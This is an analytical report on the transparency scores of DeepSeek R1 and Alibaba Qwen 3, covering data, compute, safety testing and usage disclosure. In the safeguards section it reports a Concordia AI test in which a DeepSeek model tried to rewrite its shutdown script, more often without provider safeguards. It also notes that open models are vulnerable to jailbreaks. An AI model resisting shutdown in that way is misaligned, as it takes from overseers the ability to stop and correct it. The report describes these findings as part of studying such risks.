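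### What downloadable weights cannot reveal

Training starts with mostly random weights. The training software runs a batch of text through the model, adjusts the weights slightly to improve its predictions, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The released file contains only the final weights, with no record of which document caused which adjustment. It is also too small to hold a full copy of the text, since DeepSeek trained R1's base model on about 22 tokens, or word fragments, for every parameter.

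Outsiders can sometimes get a model to reproduce a memorised passage. This is good evidence that the passage was in the training data, but it does not show whether the developer crawled a website, bought a licence or used an existing dataset, which is the information that the indicators on data sources cover. If a model fails to reproduce a book, the developer may still have trained the model on it.

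The weights reveal even less about labour. Human-written and model-generated answers both enter training as text, which normally does not include a worker's pay, country or protections. Only the developer or its suppliers have those records.

Model weights are created before release, so they cannot contain data on how people use the model afterward. Open release also makes usage harder for the developer to track, because copies running on other people's computers do not normally send usage data back. Alibaba says that people have downloaded Qwen models more than 300 million times, but Stanford CRFM gave it no point for the amount of usage because the indicator requires the number of queries per month. Download counts do not show that number, since one download might be used for an afternoon's experiment or by a business with a million customers.

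That difficulty excuses only some of the missing usage data. DeepSeek and Alibaba also run their own chatbots and sell access to models on their own servers, where they can count users and queries just as a closed developer can.

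## What do they disclose about training data, labour and compute?

DeepSeek and Alibaba disclose much more about how they trained their models than about the training data. The table shows how each company got its upstream points.

| Subdomain (indicators) | DeepSeek | Alibaba | What earned the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition (12) | 2 | 2 | The models that generated synthetic data, and the purpose |
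| Data processing (3) | 2 | 0 | What DeepSeek filters out, and why |
| Data properties (5) | 1 | 1 | The number of tokens |
| Compute (9) | 4 | 1 | Both: the provider. DeepSeek only: training time, hardware and allocation |
| Methods (3) | 2 | 2 | Training stages and their objectives |
| Other resources (2) | 0 | 0 | |
| Total (34) | 11 | 6 | |

DeepSeek scored 0 on 23 upstream indicators. On 11 of these, Stanford CRFM found relevant information but judged it insufficient. The same was true of 14 of the 28 upstream indicators where Alibaba scored 0.

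### Where the text came from

To earn the point for the indicator on data acquisition methods, a developer only has to state which methods it used: existing public datasets, web crawling (software that visits pages and copies them), data from its own products, licences, human workers, other models, or something else. It does not have to give names or quantities. Neither company received the point.

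In supplementary material to its Nature paper, DeepSeek says that it trained R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, only on "plain web pages and e-books". It adds that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek denies deliberately including such answers in the last phase of pre-training (the long initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text). This candid disclosure is relevant to the dispute over whether Chinese developers distil American models.

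The scorers gave DeepSeek 0 because it does not separate the data it crawled from the data it took from existing datasets. They mention the e-books in particular, and an author cannot find out whether DeepSeek copied a book itself or got it from someone else's collection. The scorers also wanted a full account of the data used to turn the base model into R1. That account would be complicated, because DeepSeek used an internal version of R1 to write reasoning examples for V3, and trained the released R1 partly on other data from V3's later training.

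Alibaba reports larger numbers but says even less about where its data came from. It trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, and it names broad categories such as code, science, books and synthetic data. It also says it used one Qwen2.5 model to extract text from "a large volume of PDF-like documents" and another to clean it up, which produced trillions of tokens. But it doesn't say where it got the documents, which could include scientific papers or scanned novels. Stanford CRFM concluded that Alibaba's methods of acquiring pre-training data were not clear enough.

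Other indicators require a developer to name its five largest public datasets, its crawler and its five largest licensed sources, and neither company named any of these for the model in the index. Website owners can ask a particular crawler to stay away by listing it in a file called robots.txt, but they need its name to do so. DeepSeek says in its documentation for an older model, DeepSeek LLM, that it respected such files, but it does not name its crawler. Someone asked for the name on GitHub, where DeepSeek publishes code, and got no reply. DeepSeek has named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a source for its mathematics model.

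DeepSeek says on its website that it obtains proprietary datasets from outside providers under signed agreements. Stanford CRFM quotes this statement under the indicator on acquisition methods but records no information under the two indicators on licensed data. Including the statement there would not have changed the score, because DeepSeek names no provider and gives no payment terms.

Alibaba's apparent deal with China Media Group earned no points under those two indicators either. The broadcaster reported the deal in February 2025, about two months before Qwen 3 came out, so the report doesn't show whether any of the group's material went into that model. AI companies usually keep their data licences secret. According to Wan and colleagues, IBM is the only one of the 13 companies that discloses its licensed sources, although journalists have reported many licensing deals.

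The scorers were fairly strict about user data. In the privacy policy for its Qwen Chat app, Alibaba says it may use "de-identified user content" to improve its services, including its AI models. That gives the app's users some notice, but Alibaba scored 0 on both indicators because it does not say whether its other products also contribute data. The omission matters because Alibaba also runs online shops. DeepSeek's privacy policy lists the data it collects, from prompts and uploaded files to device identifiers, but does not make clear which of its products supply training data.

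DeepSeek and Alibaba each scored two points out of twelve for data acquisition, which is typical of developers outside the top three. The average across all companies is 3.7, but IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer earned most of the points, and the other ten companies average 1.8.

### Synthetic data

Both companies earned the two points for synthetic data by naming the models that generated it and explaining its purpose. DeepSeek collected thousands of examples of step-by-step reasoning, partly from an earlier model, R1-Zero. It trained R1 on them before reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. DeepSeek says the early part of that stage was unstable without these examples.

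Alibaba used synthetic data on a much larger scale. It used its Qwen2.5 models to generate trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and code for pre-training. For later training, the reasoning model QwQ-32B generated several candidate answers to each question, which Alibaba then filtered. The scorers counted four sources in all. Alibaba does not disclose the exact share of the 36 trillion tokens that is synthetic, and the two indicators do not require it to.

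These sources are the easiest to disclose because both developers mostly used their own models. The points don't cover the web pages, books and PDF files that supplied the rest of the data.

### Filtering the data

DeepSeek earned two points for data processing that Alibaba did not. DeepSeek says it screens out personal information and uses filters to remove hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and material that may infringe someone's rights. It also looks for bias with a mix of algorithms and manual review. The scorers accepted this as a description of the methods and their purposes. They withheld the third point because DeepSeek doesn't explain how the filters work, for example whether they use a trained classifier or a list of forbidden words.

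Alibaba's account is more technical. It labelled more than 30 trillion tokens for educational value, subject and safety, among other things, and used the labels to filter the data and choose the mixture. It tested different mixtures on small models first. The scorers gave it 0 on all three indicators, saying it did not describe specific methods or how it processed pre-training text.

That second ground is hard to reconcile with the passage on labelling, which is about pre-training text. A better argument for the score is that DeepSeek says what it removed and Alibaba never does. Even so, the standard in the notes is disclosure of *all* the processing methods, and DeepSeek's list leaves out routine steps such as removing duplicates. If the scorers had treated the two descriptions alike, the companies' scores would be two points closer.

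### Size, languages and subjects

DeepSeek and Alibaba each score one of five points for data properties, for disclosing how much data they used. Of the other eleven companies, only IBM, Writer and Meta also disclose this, and the remaining eight score no points for data properties.

DeepSeek pre-trained R1's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens. To get a total for R1, the scorers added the 800,000 examples from a later training stage, which at about 5,000 tokens each come to about 4 billion tokens, less than 0.03% of the pre-training data. Alibaba's 36 trillion tokens include more than 30 trillion in a general first stage, about 5 trillion with more science, code and reasoning, and hundreds of billions in long documents.

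Neither company gives the proportions that the index asks for. To get the point for languages, a developer must report the share of every language that makes up at least 1% of the text. Alibaba lists all 119 languages that Qwen 3 supports but gives no percentages, so readers can't tell whether the training data included a billion words of Swahili or a few million. DeepSeek says only that it raised the share of mathematics and code compared with its previous model and added more languages besides English and Chinese.

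The last two indicators in this group concern access to training data. A developer gets one point for naming an independent party that can inspect the data directly, and another for listing all its public and purchasable data and where to get it. The second requirement comes from the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI. Stanford CRFM found no relevant information from DeepSeek or Alibaba on either indicator.

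### The people behind the data

Indicator 10 covers the workers' pay, location and protections, and two other indicators cover where the human-made data came from and what instructions the developer gave. Both companies scored 0 on all three, and the team found no information on wages, countries, protections or instructions for either.

Alibaba reports in its paper that human annotators checked answers where QwQ-32B kept failing. The scorers noted that the company does not explain its relationship to these annotators or say whether it used human annotation elsewhere. The annotators could be Alibaba's own engineers or temporary workers at a contractor.

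Human annotators refined the examples that DeepSeek used for R1 before reinforcement learning. There were only thousands of these examples, but DeepSeek designed them to set the format of the model's answers, including a summary at the end, so the annotators probably had more influence than one would expect from so few examples.

DeepSeek's paper on V3 lists contributors under "Data Annotation", alongside research and engineering staff and a business and compliance group, which suggests that at least some annotators work for DeepSeek itself. Stanford CRFM cites the list under the indicator on organisation charts but records no information under the indicator on human data sources. The list would probably not have earned the point for human data sources anyway, because DeepSeek does not say whether it also uses outside suppliers.

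In 2024, several companies answered the index's questions about labour by saying they used none. DeepSeek and Alibaba could not truthfully give that answer, because they report using labour in their own papers.

### Compute

DeepSeek scores four of the nine points for compute, which places it third behind IBM and Writer, which both score nine. Without those two, the other eleven companies, DeepSeek among them, average 1.1. Wan and colleagues observe that the developers of the models thought to have used the most compute are the least open about it.

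| Indicator | DeepSeek | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | 0: processor hours, but no count of operations | 0: number of tokens only |
| Compute including experiments | 0 | 0 |
| Training time | 1: 67 days and about 2.8 million processor hours | 0: partial figures only |
| Hardware | 1: 2,048 Nvidia H800s for V3, 512 for R1 | 0 |
| Provider | 1: its own cluster | 1: Alibaba Cloud |
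| Energy | 0 | 0 |
| Carbon emissions | 0 | 0 |
| Water | 0 | 0 |
| Internal allocation | 1: processor hours for each stage | 0 |

DeepSeek says that pre-training V3 took 2.664 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor working for one hour) on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 processor for the Chinese market. This took about 55 days on a cluster of 2,048 processors. R1 added 147,000 GPU-hours and about 12 days. The scorers' total of 2.8 million seems to leave out the 119,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek used to teach V3 to handle longer texts. Including them brings the total to about 2.9 million, but the index asks for only one significant figure, and both totals round to 3 million.

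Some of the compute points look generous. The allocation indicator covers how a company divides its compute among teams, and the sample answer has a separate share for safety. DeepSeek instead gives a breakdown by training stage, which is still informative. Pre-training took about 91% of the GPU-hours, and the stages that produced R1 took about 5%. But the breakdown doesn't show how much compute, if any, went to a safety team.

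Alibaba received its only compute point for a sentence in its documentation saying that Alibaba Cloud developed Qwen independently. The scorers inferred that Alibaba Cloud also supplied the processors, which is very likely true, although Alibaba does not say so there. Alibaba reports that distilling a smaller model took a tenth of the GPU-hours of the full four-stage method. It also published GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model, but gives no total for Qwen 3.

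Neither company discloses its energy use, carbon emissions or water use. Ten of the thirteen companies publish none of this information, and Meta is the only large American technology company that publishes any. Readers can roughly estimate the energy that DeepSeek's processors used from its 2.9 million GPU-hours. Meta gives the H100's maximum power as 700 watts, and if the H800 draws the same, the total is about 2,000 megawatt-hours at most, not counting cooling and other equipment. The same estimate is impossible for Qwen 3 because its GPU-hours are undisclosed.

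### Why GPU-hours and dollars earned no points

DeepSeek scored 0 for both compute usage and model cost, although it published the GPU-hours for every main stage of training and put a price on them.

To earn the point for compute usage, a developer must disclose how much computation the training took, normally in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication, and explain how it measured or estimated the figure. GPU-hours show how long the processors were busy, but not how fast they worked. Processors spend part of their time waiting for data, and their speed can easily differ by a factor of two between training runs. The scorers gave DeepSeek no point because it had not provided the FLOPs directly, though they acknowledged that outsiders could estimate them from the GPU-hours by assuming a conversion factor.

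For other indicators, the scorers did the arithmetic themselves. They calculated training time by multiplying and adding numbers from two papers, and data size by combining an average length with a count of examples. Those calculations needed only published numbers, while converting GPU-hours into FLOPs requires an assumption that DeepSeek did not supply. The distinction is defensible, though narrow. Since the notes allow estimates, DeepSeek could have earned the point by adding one sentence.

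The scorers have a stronger case on cost. DeepSeek multiplied V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour to get $5.576 million. Its $294,000 figure for R1 matches 147,000 GPU-hours at the same price. The two figures total about $5.9 million. Quoting $294,000 as the cost of R1 leaves out the base model, which accounts for about 95% of that total.

The indicator covers the cost of building the model, and the sample answer includes data, staff and experiments as well as the final run. DeepSeek's figures cover only processing time for the training itself, priced at a market rental rate although the company owns its cluster. The scorers gave DeepSeek 0 because these figures leave out all costs other than compute.

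IBM's disclosure shows how much of a model's cost can fall outside the final pre-training run. IBM spent 10 million dollars on its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model, by its own account, but only 2 million of that went on the final run. Data processing cost 4 million, the search for good training settings 2 million, and later training and its experiments the remaining 2 million. Wan and colleagues report that only IBM and Writer disclose a total cost. The final run may make up quite a different share of DeepSeek's spending, but the 5.9 million dollars DeepSeek reports is certainly a minimum rather than a total.

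### Estimating the compute from published numbers

A reader doesn't need GPU-hours to estimate the compute, because there is a standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each training token, a model does about two operations per active parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The count includes only active parameters because many large models, including R1 and the largest Qwen 3, are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for any one token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, and the largest Qwen 3 model uses 22 billion of its 235 billion.

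The same method works for newer models if the developer publishes both inputs. DeepSeek does so in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its technical report on two preview models. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash has 284 billion.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (base of R1) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen 3, 235 billion parameters | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
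| Qwen 3, 32 billion parameters | 32 billion | 36 trillion | 6.9 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

The largest Qwen 3 model probably took about 1.5 times as much compute to train as DeepSeek-V3. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 took more than either, because it uses all its parameters for every token. Alibaba would therefore have to give a separate compute figure for each Qwen 3 model. DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about three times as much compute as V3, and V4-Flash took somewhat less than V3.

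DeepSeek's GPU-hours provide a check on the estimate for V3. Performing 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 2.664 million GPU-hours requires each GPU to average about 340 trillion per second. That is roughly a third of the H800's theoretical maximum at 16-bit precision, a plausible rate for a large cluster. Using the GPU-hours alone and assuming 20% to 50% of that maximum would give anything from 1.9 to 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations. The scorers were therefore right that converting GPU-hours to operations is imprecise, but the parameter and token counts give a much more precise estimate.

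The approximation leaves out part of the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text, so the figures are a little low. It also covers only pre-training, and the token counts above exclude the text generated during reinforcement learning. Judging by GPU-hours, R1's later stages added around 5% to its compute if the processors worked at a similar rate. Nobody outside the companies can estimate the compute for experiments and failed runs, which a separate indicator covers.

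The scores of zero on compute usage make DeepSeek and Alibaba look more secretive than they are, because a reader can calculate the compute to about one significant figure, which is enough for a rough comparison of models. Greater precision matters near a legal threshold. Under the EU's AI Act, as enacted in 2024, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The estimate for V4-Pro is 3% below that threshold and excludes later training. That is too close for an outsider's estimate to settle, but a count by DeepSeek would settle it.

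### Training stages, code and staff

Both companies earned the points for describing their training stages and the objective of each, which only about half of the 13 companies did. DeepSeek describes its stages in two papers. It pre-trained V3-Base, extended the length of text the model could handle, trained it on the reasoning examples, and then used reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. DeepSeek used the resulting model to generate new examples and kept the good ones. It retrained the base model on these and on V3's data for tasks such as writing, then did another round of reinforcement learning on all kinds of prompts.

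Alibaba's paper describes three stages of pre-training, then four later stages for teaching the model when and how long to reason: a first set of reasoning examples, reinforcement learning on reasoning, a stage that combines the reasoning and direct-answer modes, and general reinforcement learning. The scorers counted two later stages instead of four, apparently because Alibaba lists two aims for this part of the training, but it deserves the point on either count.

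An outsider still could not repeat the training. DeepSeek released code for running R1 but not for training it, and the index team found no training code for Qwen 3. IBM is the only company that earned the point for training code, although the index does not require the code to match what the developer used internally. Neither Chinese company published an organisation chart. Both list the contributors to their papers, but not the size of each team.

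DeepSeek has continued to describe its methods in detail. For *DeepSeek-V4*, it first trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, using examples and then reinforcement learning. It then had a single model write its own answers and trained it to match the specialists' predictions on them. These descriptions, along with the token counts for both models, would probably let V4 keep R1's points for data size, training stages and objectives under the 2025 rules.

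## What do they disclose about testing, safeguards and use?

DeepSeek and Alibaba publish many results showing how well their models solve problems, but much less about the harm those models could do and almost nothing about who uses them. The table covers the ten subdomains on these subjects, which contain half of the index's 100 indicators.

| Subdomain (indicators) | DeepSeek | Alibaba | What earned the points |
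|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities (4) | 2 | 2 | Skills targeted in training, benchmark results |
| Risks (5) | 1 | 0 | A list of risks |
| Model mitigations (5) | 1 | 0 | Training for harmlessness |
| Usage data (5) | 0 | 0 | |
| Impact (7) | 0 | 0 | |
| Post-deployment monitoring (7) | 0 | 0 | |
| Model behaviour policy (4) | 3 | 2 | Both: default instructions, visible reasoning. DeepSeek only: intended traits |
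| Downstream mitigations (5) | 0 | 2 | Protections for outside developers and business customers |
| Acceptable use policy (5) | 3 | 3 | Who may use the model, for what, and how the company enforces this |
| Accountability (3) | 1 | 1 | Commitments to governments |
| Total (50) | 11 | 10 | |

### Tests of what the models can do

Both companies score 50% on capabilities. Each earned one point for naming the skills it worked on in post-training and one for publishing benchmark results at release. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. DeepSeek tested R1 on 18 benchmarks, including ones for general knowledge, programming and a Chinese mathematics olympiad. Alibaba took 64 answers from Qwen 3 for each problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and averaged the results.

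DeepSeek's point for naming its model's skills looks lenient, because the passage Stanford CRFM quotes is mostly about abilities that emerged in the experimental model R1-Zero, such as checking its own work. Alibaba gives a proper list, including following a required format and using tools.

The two missing points are for information that would help outsiders check the results. One requires open-source code and prompts for repeating the tests. Most of Alibaba's benchmarks are public, but four are its own, and the index team could not tell whether it ran the public ones with the standard code. The omission matters less for an open-weight model, since anyone with the hardware can rerun the public benchmarks.

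The other point Alibaba missed is for disclosing how much the training data overlaps with the test questions. A model that saw a question during training may remember the answer, which would inflate its score. Stanford CRFM notes that Alibaba published this overlap for Qwen 2 but not for Qwen 3. Alibaba removed some examples from later training that looked too similar to its validation questions, but it hasn't disclosed how many benchmark questions were in the 36 trillion tokens of pre-training text, and outsiders can't check without the data.

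### Tests of what could go wrong

A risk test measures how often a model does something harmful, such as helping with a cyberattack. Stanford CRFM found no results from such tests for DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen 3. DeepSeek scores 20% on both risks and model mitigations, and Alibaba scores 0% on both. The table also includes the risk thresholds indicator, which the index places in the release subdomain.

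| Indicator | DeepSeek | Alibaba | What earns the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks considered | 1 | 0 | A complete list |
| Risk test results | 0 | 0 | Figures for most of the listed risks, published at release |
| Repeating the risk tests | 0 | 0 | Open source code and prompts |
| Outside testing before release | 0 | 0 | Testers' names, terms and payments, or a statement that there were none |
| Contracted risk evaluators | 0 | 0 | Numbers of each type, or a statement that there were none |
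| Mitigations used | 1 | 0 | A complete list |
| Risk that each mitigation addresses | 0 | 0 | A match between the two lists |
| Effect of the mitigations | 0 | 0 | Risk test results before and after |
| Repeating the tests of mitigations | 0 | 0 | Open source code and prompts |
| Protection of the weights from theft | 0 | 0 | Specific measures, or a statement that there are none |
| Risk thresholds | 0 | 0 | Harms scored, method, and what blocks or delays a release, or a statement that there are none |

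The risks DeepSeek lists are hallucination (false statements presented as fact), privacy, copyright, data security, content safety, bias and discrimination. The list does not mention help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, two of the risks in the index's sample answer. The scorers accepted it because the indicator covers only the risks a developer considered and does not assess whether it should have considered others.

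DeepSeek is less precise about hallucinations than about its models' abilities, even though it lists hallucinations as a risk. When it upgraded R1 in May 2025, it reported that the model's score on AIME problems rose from 70.0 to 87.5. In the same change log, it described hallucinations as "significantly suppressed" but gave no figure.

DeepSeek earned the point for mitigations with a second round of reinforcement learning that rewarded R1 for being helpful and harmless. The company does not explain which of its listed risks this training was meant to reduce, or how much difference it made.

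In the sample answers, an imaginary company tests its model on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, before and after safety training. The success rate of attacks involving cybersecurity falls from 56% to 10%. DeepSeek would have earned four more points if it had published a similar study at release, covering most of its listed risks and including the code and prompts. That seems like modest extra work for a company that ran 18 capability benchmarks.

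Alibaba's score of zero is slightly harsh. Alibaba tested its model at several stages of training on CounterFactQA, one of its own benchmarks, which checks whether the model notices a false premise or invents an answer. This tests for hallucination, which DeepSeek counts as a risk. But Alibaba reported it as a test of ability and published no list of risks, so it could not satisfy an indicator that requires results for most of the risks listed.

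Neither company disclosed whether an independent party had tested its model before release. In the sample answer, the developer names METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, and states that METR decides whether to publish the results. Outside testing before release is especially valuable for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

### DeepSeek's thresholds of December 2026

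When the index team scored DeepSeek, the company had disclosed no thresholds at which a risk would delay or stop a release. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of a new policy on systemic risks. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* lists four areas the policy covers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The list of risks that earned DeepSeek its point in 2025 names none of these.

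In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with existing ones and assigns it to a tier:

- **L1:** The model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may release the weights after a safety assessment.
- **L2:** The model at least matches the strongest open-weight model but not the frontier models that companies offer only through controlled services. DeepSeek must analyse the risks further, apply safeguards and get approval from a new ethics committee.
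- **L3:** The model at least matches those frontier models. The committee may approve release of the weights only if an assessment finds a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the company's red lines, the limits it has set on acceptable risk.

DeepSeek will approve online service and open-weight release separately, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The journalist 刘 explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026) that before DeepSeek releases a model openly, it will test the model without the filters that protect its own services. The tests cover what a model can do, what it tends to do and how well the safeguards work. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek may pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

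Under the 2025 rules, this policy would probably earn DeepSeek the point for risk thresholds. The ethics committee, which will have at least seven members, would probably earn the company the point for having a body that reviews models before release.

The tiers have a weakness, however, because they depend on other developers' models rather than on a fixed level of danger. If a competitor releases a more capable open-weight model, a DeepSeek model can drop from L2 to L1 without becoming safer. This approach has some justification, since a model that adds nothing to what attackers can already download probably does little extra harm. But it allows the level of danger that DeepSeek accepts without committee approval to rise as competitors release more capable open-weight models.

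Outsiders will also find it hard to check how DeepSeek applies the policy. For an L3 model, the company has to document the safety margin only in internal records. 刘 adds that it is not yet clear whether AI companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

### How often Chinese developers publish safety results

SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The nine were Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which cites Reuters, gives the main results:

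| Safety disclosure | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published result that matches the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Of these, available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Some disclosure, but no matching result | 13 | 1.5% |
| No disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

For 22 of the 31 models with results, people could therefore use the model before they could read about its safety.

The count gives a small model for phones the same weight as a flagship. If SemiAnalysis counted each size separately, Qwen 3 makes up eight releases, and a developer that tested only the largest would have a result for one of the eight. The period covered also begins before ChatGPT's release, when few developers in any country published such tests.

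If each company had made only five major releases in the whole period, or 45 in total, the 31 results could cover as many as two thirds of them, but the nine results available by launch could cover at most a fifth. The finding that Chinese developers rarely publish safety results on time is therefore fairly secure. The 3.6% figure depends heavily on what counts as a release, and without the same count for American developers, it cannot show that Chinese developers are worse.

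Companies may run tests without publishing the results. Digitimes cites a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek completed an evaluation of frontier risks but did not publish it. The scope and date of that evaluation are unknown. Chinese companies can also register for safety assessments by CAICT, a government-affiliated research institute, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

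Some Chinese developers have published more. DeepSeek's first public safety evaluation appeared in Nature with the R1 paper in September 2025. According to Longterm Wiki's *DeepSeek Warns of Jailbreak Risks in Open-Source AI Models*, the evaluation found that open models, including R1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, are particularly vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

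Stanford CRFM still gave DeepSeek 0 for risk test results, saying that the company had provided no information. That explanation doesn't account for the evaluation in the Nature paper, which the scorers used as evidence for other indicators. The score itself is correct, because the indicator requires results at release and DeepSeek released R1 eight months before the paper appeared.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, had also become more open about how it assesses risks. The institute's reviewers still found gaps in what companies disclosed, including about key risks. Z.ai left one such gap with its GLM-5.2 model, for which it reported no results on benchmarks of hacking ability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, evaluated the model and found it about as capable at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had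 released in February 2026.

### Safeguards around the model

A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, and it can add filters to the service that runs the model. People who download the weights get the training but not the filters. In a test by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% with them, ChinaTechNews reports. Anyone who runs a downloaded model therefore needs to know which protections to add.

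Alibaba scores 40% on downstream mitigations because of its protections for outside developers and business customers. DeepSeek scores 0%. It mentions safety monitoring in its privacy policy and gives recommendations for running R1 on Hugging Face, but the scorers did not accept these as descriptions of safeguards or guidance on responsible use. The remaining indicator in this group covers ways to detect model-written text. DeepSeek's terms mention disclosing AI-generated content, but not how to detect it.

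A developer can also satisfy all five indicators by stating that it has no such measures. A hospital building a service on R1 would then at least know that it had to provide its own protections.

### Rules for users and for the model

Both companies score 60% on acceptable use policy. DeepSeek bars users in countries under comprehensive sanctions, lists forbidden uses such as harassment and incitement to violence, and sets penalties ranging from warnings to account bans. DeepSeek's point for enforcement looks generous, because the passage Stanford CRFM quotes describes how the company punishes violations but not how it detects them.

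The companies' usage rules apply to their own services. DeepSeek released R1's weights under the MIT licence, which does not prohibit any particular uses, and Alibaba chose the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence for Qwen 3. Someone banned from DeepSeek's chatbot can still download R1 and run it elsewhere.

The two missing points are for enforcement statistics and regional differences. Neither company reports how many accounts it has suspended or why, and DeepSeek does not explain how its rules vary by country. One of its user agreements tells users not to enter content that leads to illegal output, such as "subverting state power" or undermining national unity. The list of forbidden content in its English terms of use focuses on matters such as hate, pornography and violence. Readers cannot tell from these documents which users each set of rules covers.

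Neither company discloses what its model must refuse to answer. DeepSeek's agreement restricts what users may do but doesn't set a policy for the model's own behaviour. The only way to find out which political questions R1 is meant to decline is to ask it those questions.

Most of the points for model behaviour are for less revealing information. DeepSeek earned one for stating in its paper that R1 should be helpful and harmless. It earned another for disclosing its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. The evidence is a single sentence in the developer documentation: "You are a helpful assistant."

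### Who uses the models

DeepSeek and Alibaba both score 0% on usage data and impact, but Alibaba has published considerably more about how its models are used. It says its Quark app, which runs on Qwen 3, has more than 200 million users in China. It also reports more than 90,000 business deployments in Qwen's first year, names customers such as Xiaomi and AstraZeneca, and has announced a project with the government of Sarawak in Malaysia.

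None of this earned a point. The index scores whether companies disclose the monthly users of their five main products, the split between consumers and businesses, their five largest business customers and their five largest government contracts. Alibaba's figures don't provide this information, and the one for business deployments predates Qwen 3. DeepSeek lists outside apps that use its models but doesn't say which are the largest.

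An outsider cannot tell how many people use R1 or Qwen 3 each month, in which countries, or for what purposes. If researchers found that R1 gave dangerous medical advice, a health ministry could not use DeepSeek's disclosures to estimate how many patients had seen it or to identify which hospitals to warn.

Users also learn little about what happens to their data. DeepSeek says it doesn't use conversations for pre-training but may use them to improve its models. Neither company explains how quickly a deletion request affects a model already trained on the data.

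Open weights explain only a small part of this lack of disclosure. DeepSeek normally cannot know how much people use other companies' copies of R1, where those users are, which products depend on the copies, or whether someone has removed the safeguards or is using the model for fraud. But only three of the twelve indicators on usage and impact, those on the amount of use, countries and outside products, cover use beyond the developer's own services.

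The index makes some allowance for the problem even in those three. It accepts incomplete figures for countries, and a developer earns the point for outside products by saying it has no data on them. The questions about business customers cover only the channels for which a developer has usage data.

### Incidents and oversight

Both companies score 0% on the seven indicators for post-deployment monitoring, which cover how a company finds out about problems after release and what it tells the public. Open weights are an even weaker excuse here, because most of these indicators concern the company's own policies and procedures.

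DeepSeek has a button on its website for reporting vulnerabilities, which opens an email to its security team. The company does not say how quickly it will respond or whether it will publish the outcome. Its terms of use forbid probing or testing its systems for vulnerabilities without permission, so a researcher who finds a flaw in the chatbot has no assurance that DeepSeek will not take legal action. Testing the downloaded weights carries less risk, since the licence allows it.

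DeepSeek's zero on the indicator for legal protection of researchers is reasonable, though the scorers could have been more generous. A developer can earn the point by stating clearly that researchers have no such protection, and the ban in DeepSeek's terms comes close to that. But DeepSeek does not say in its terms what it would do about someone who broke the ban in good faith.

Neither company discloses which security breaches or cases of serious misuse have involved its models. A company can get full marks without disclosing this, because the index requires a policy on reporting incidents, not a list of them. Chinese rules require companies to report incidents, as the Future of Life Institute notes, but those reports go to regulators rather than the public.

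Each company earned one of the three accountability points by disclosing its commitments to government. DeepSeek named China's AI Safety and Security Commitments Framework. It added that China relies on legislation and regulatory oversight as well as voluntary promises, so such commitments are a poor basis for comparing companies across countries. The objection is fair, but a company only has to list its commitments to earn the point.

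Neither company had disclosed a policy to protect whistleblowers by the 2025 index. This gap makes the others more serious because the public may depend on employees to reveal a problem when a company publishes neither its risk tests nor its incidents.

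## How do Chinese models fare on openness indices?

Openness indices rate what a developer releases with a model, so they give open weights much more weight than the FMTI, where open weights earn a single point. Models from Chinese companies rank well above closed American models and well below OLMo, the open source family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit. One Chinese model, developed by a university, ranks above OLMo on one index.

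### Three ways to measure openness

A small team at Radboud University in the Netherlands runs the European Open Source AI Index, which ranks models by openness. Reviewers assess each model on twelve criteria, and a developer can partly meet a criterion. Versions from 2025 had two more criteria, on software packages and online access. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), the index's founders, compare openness to press freedom, which also comes in degrees and has several components.

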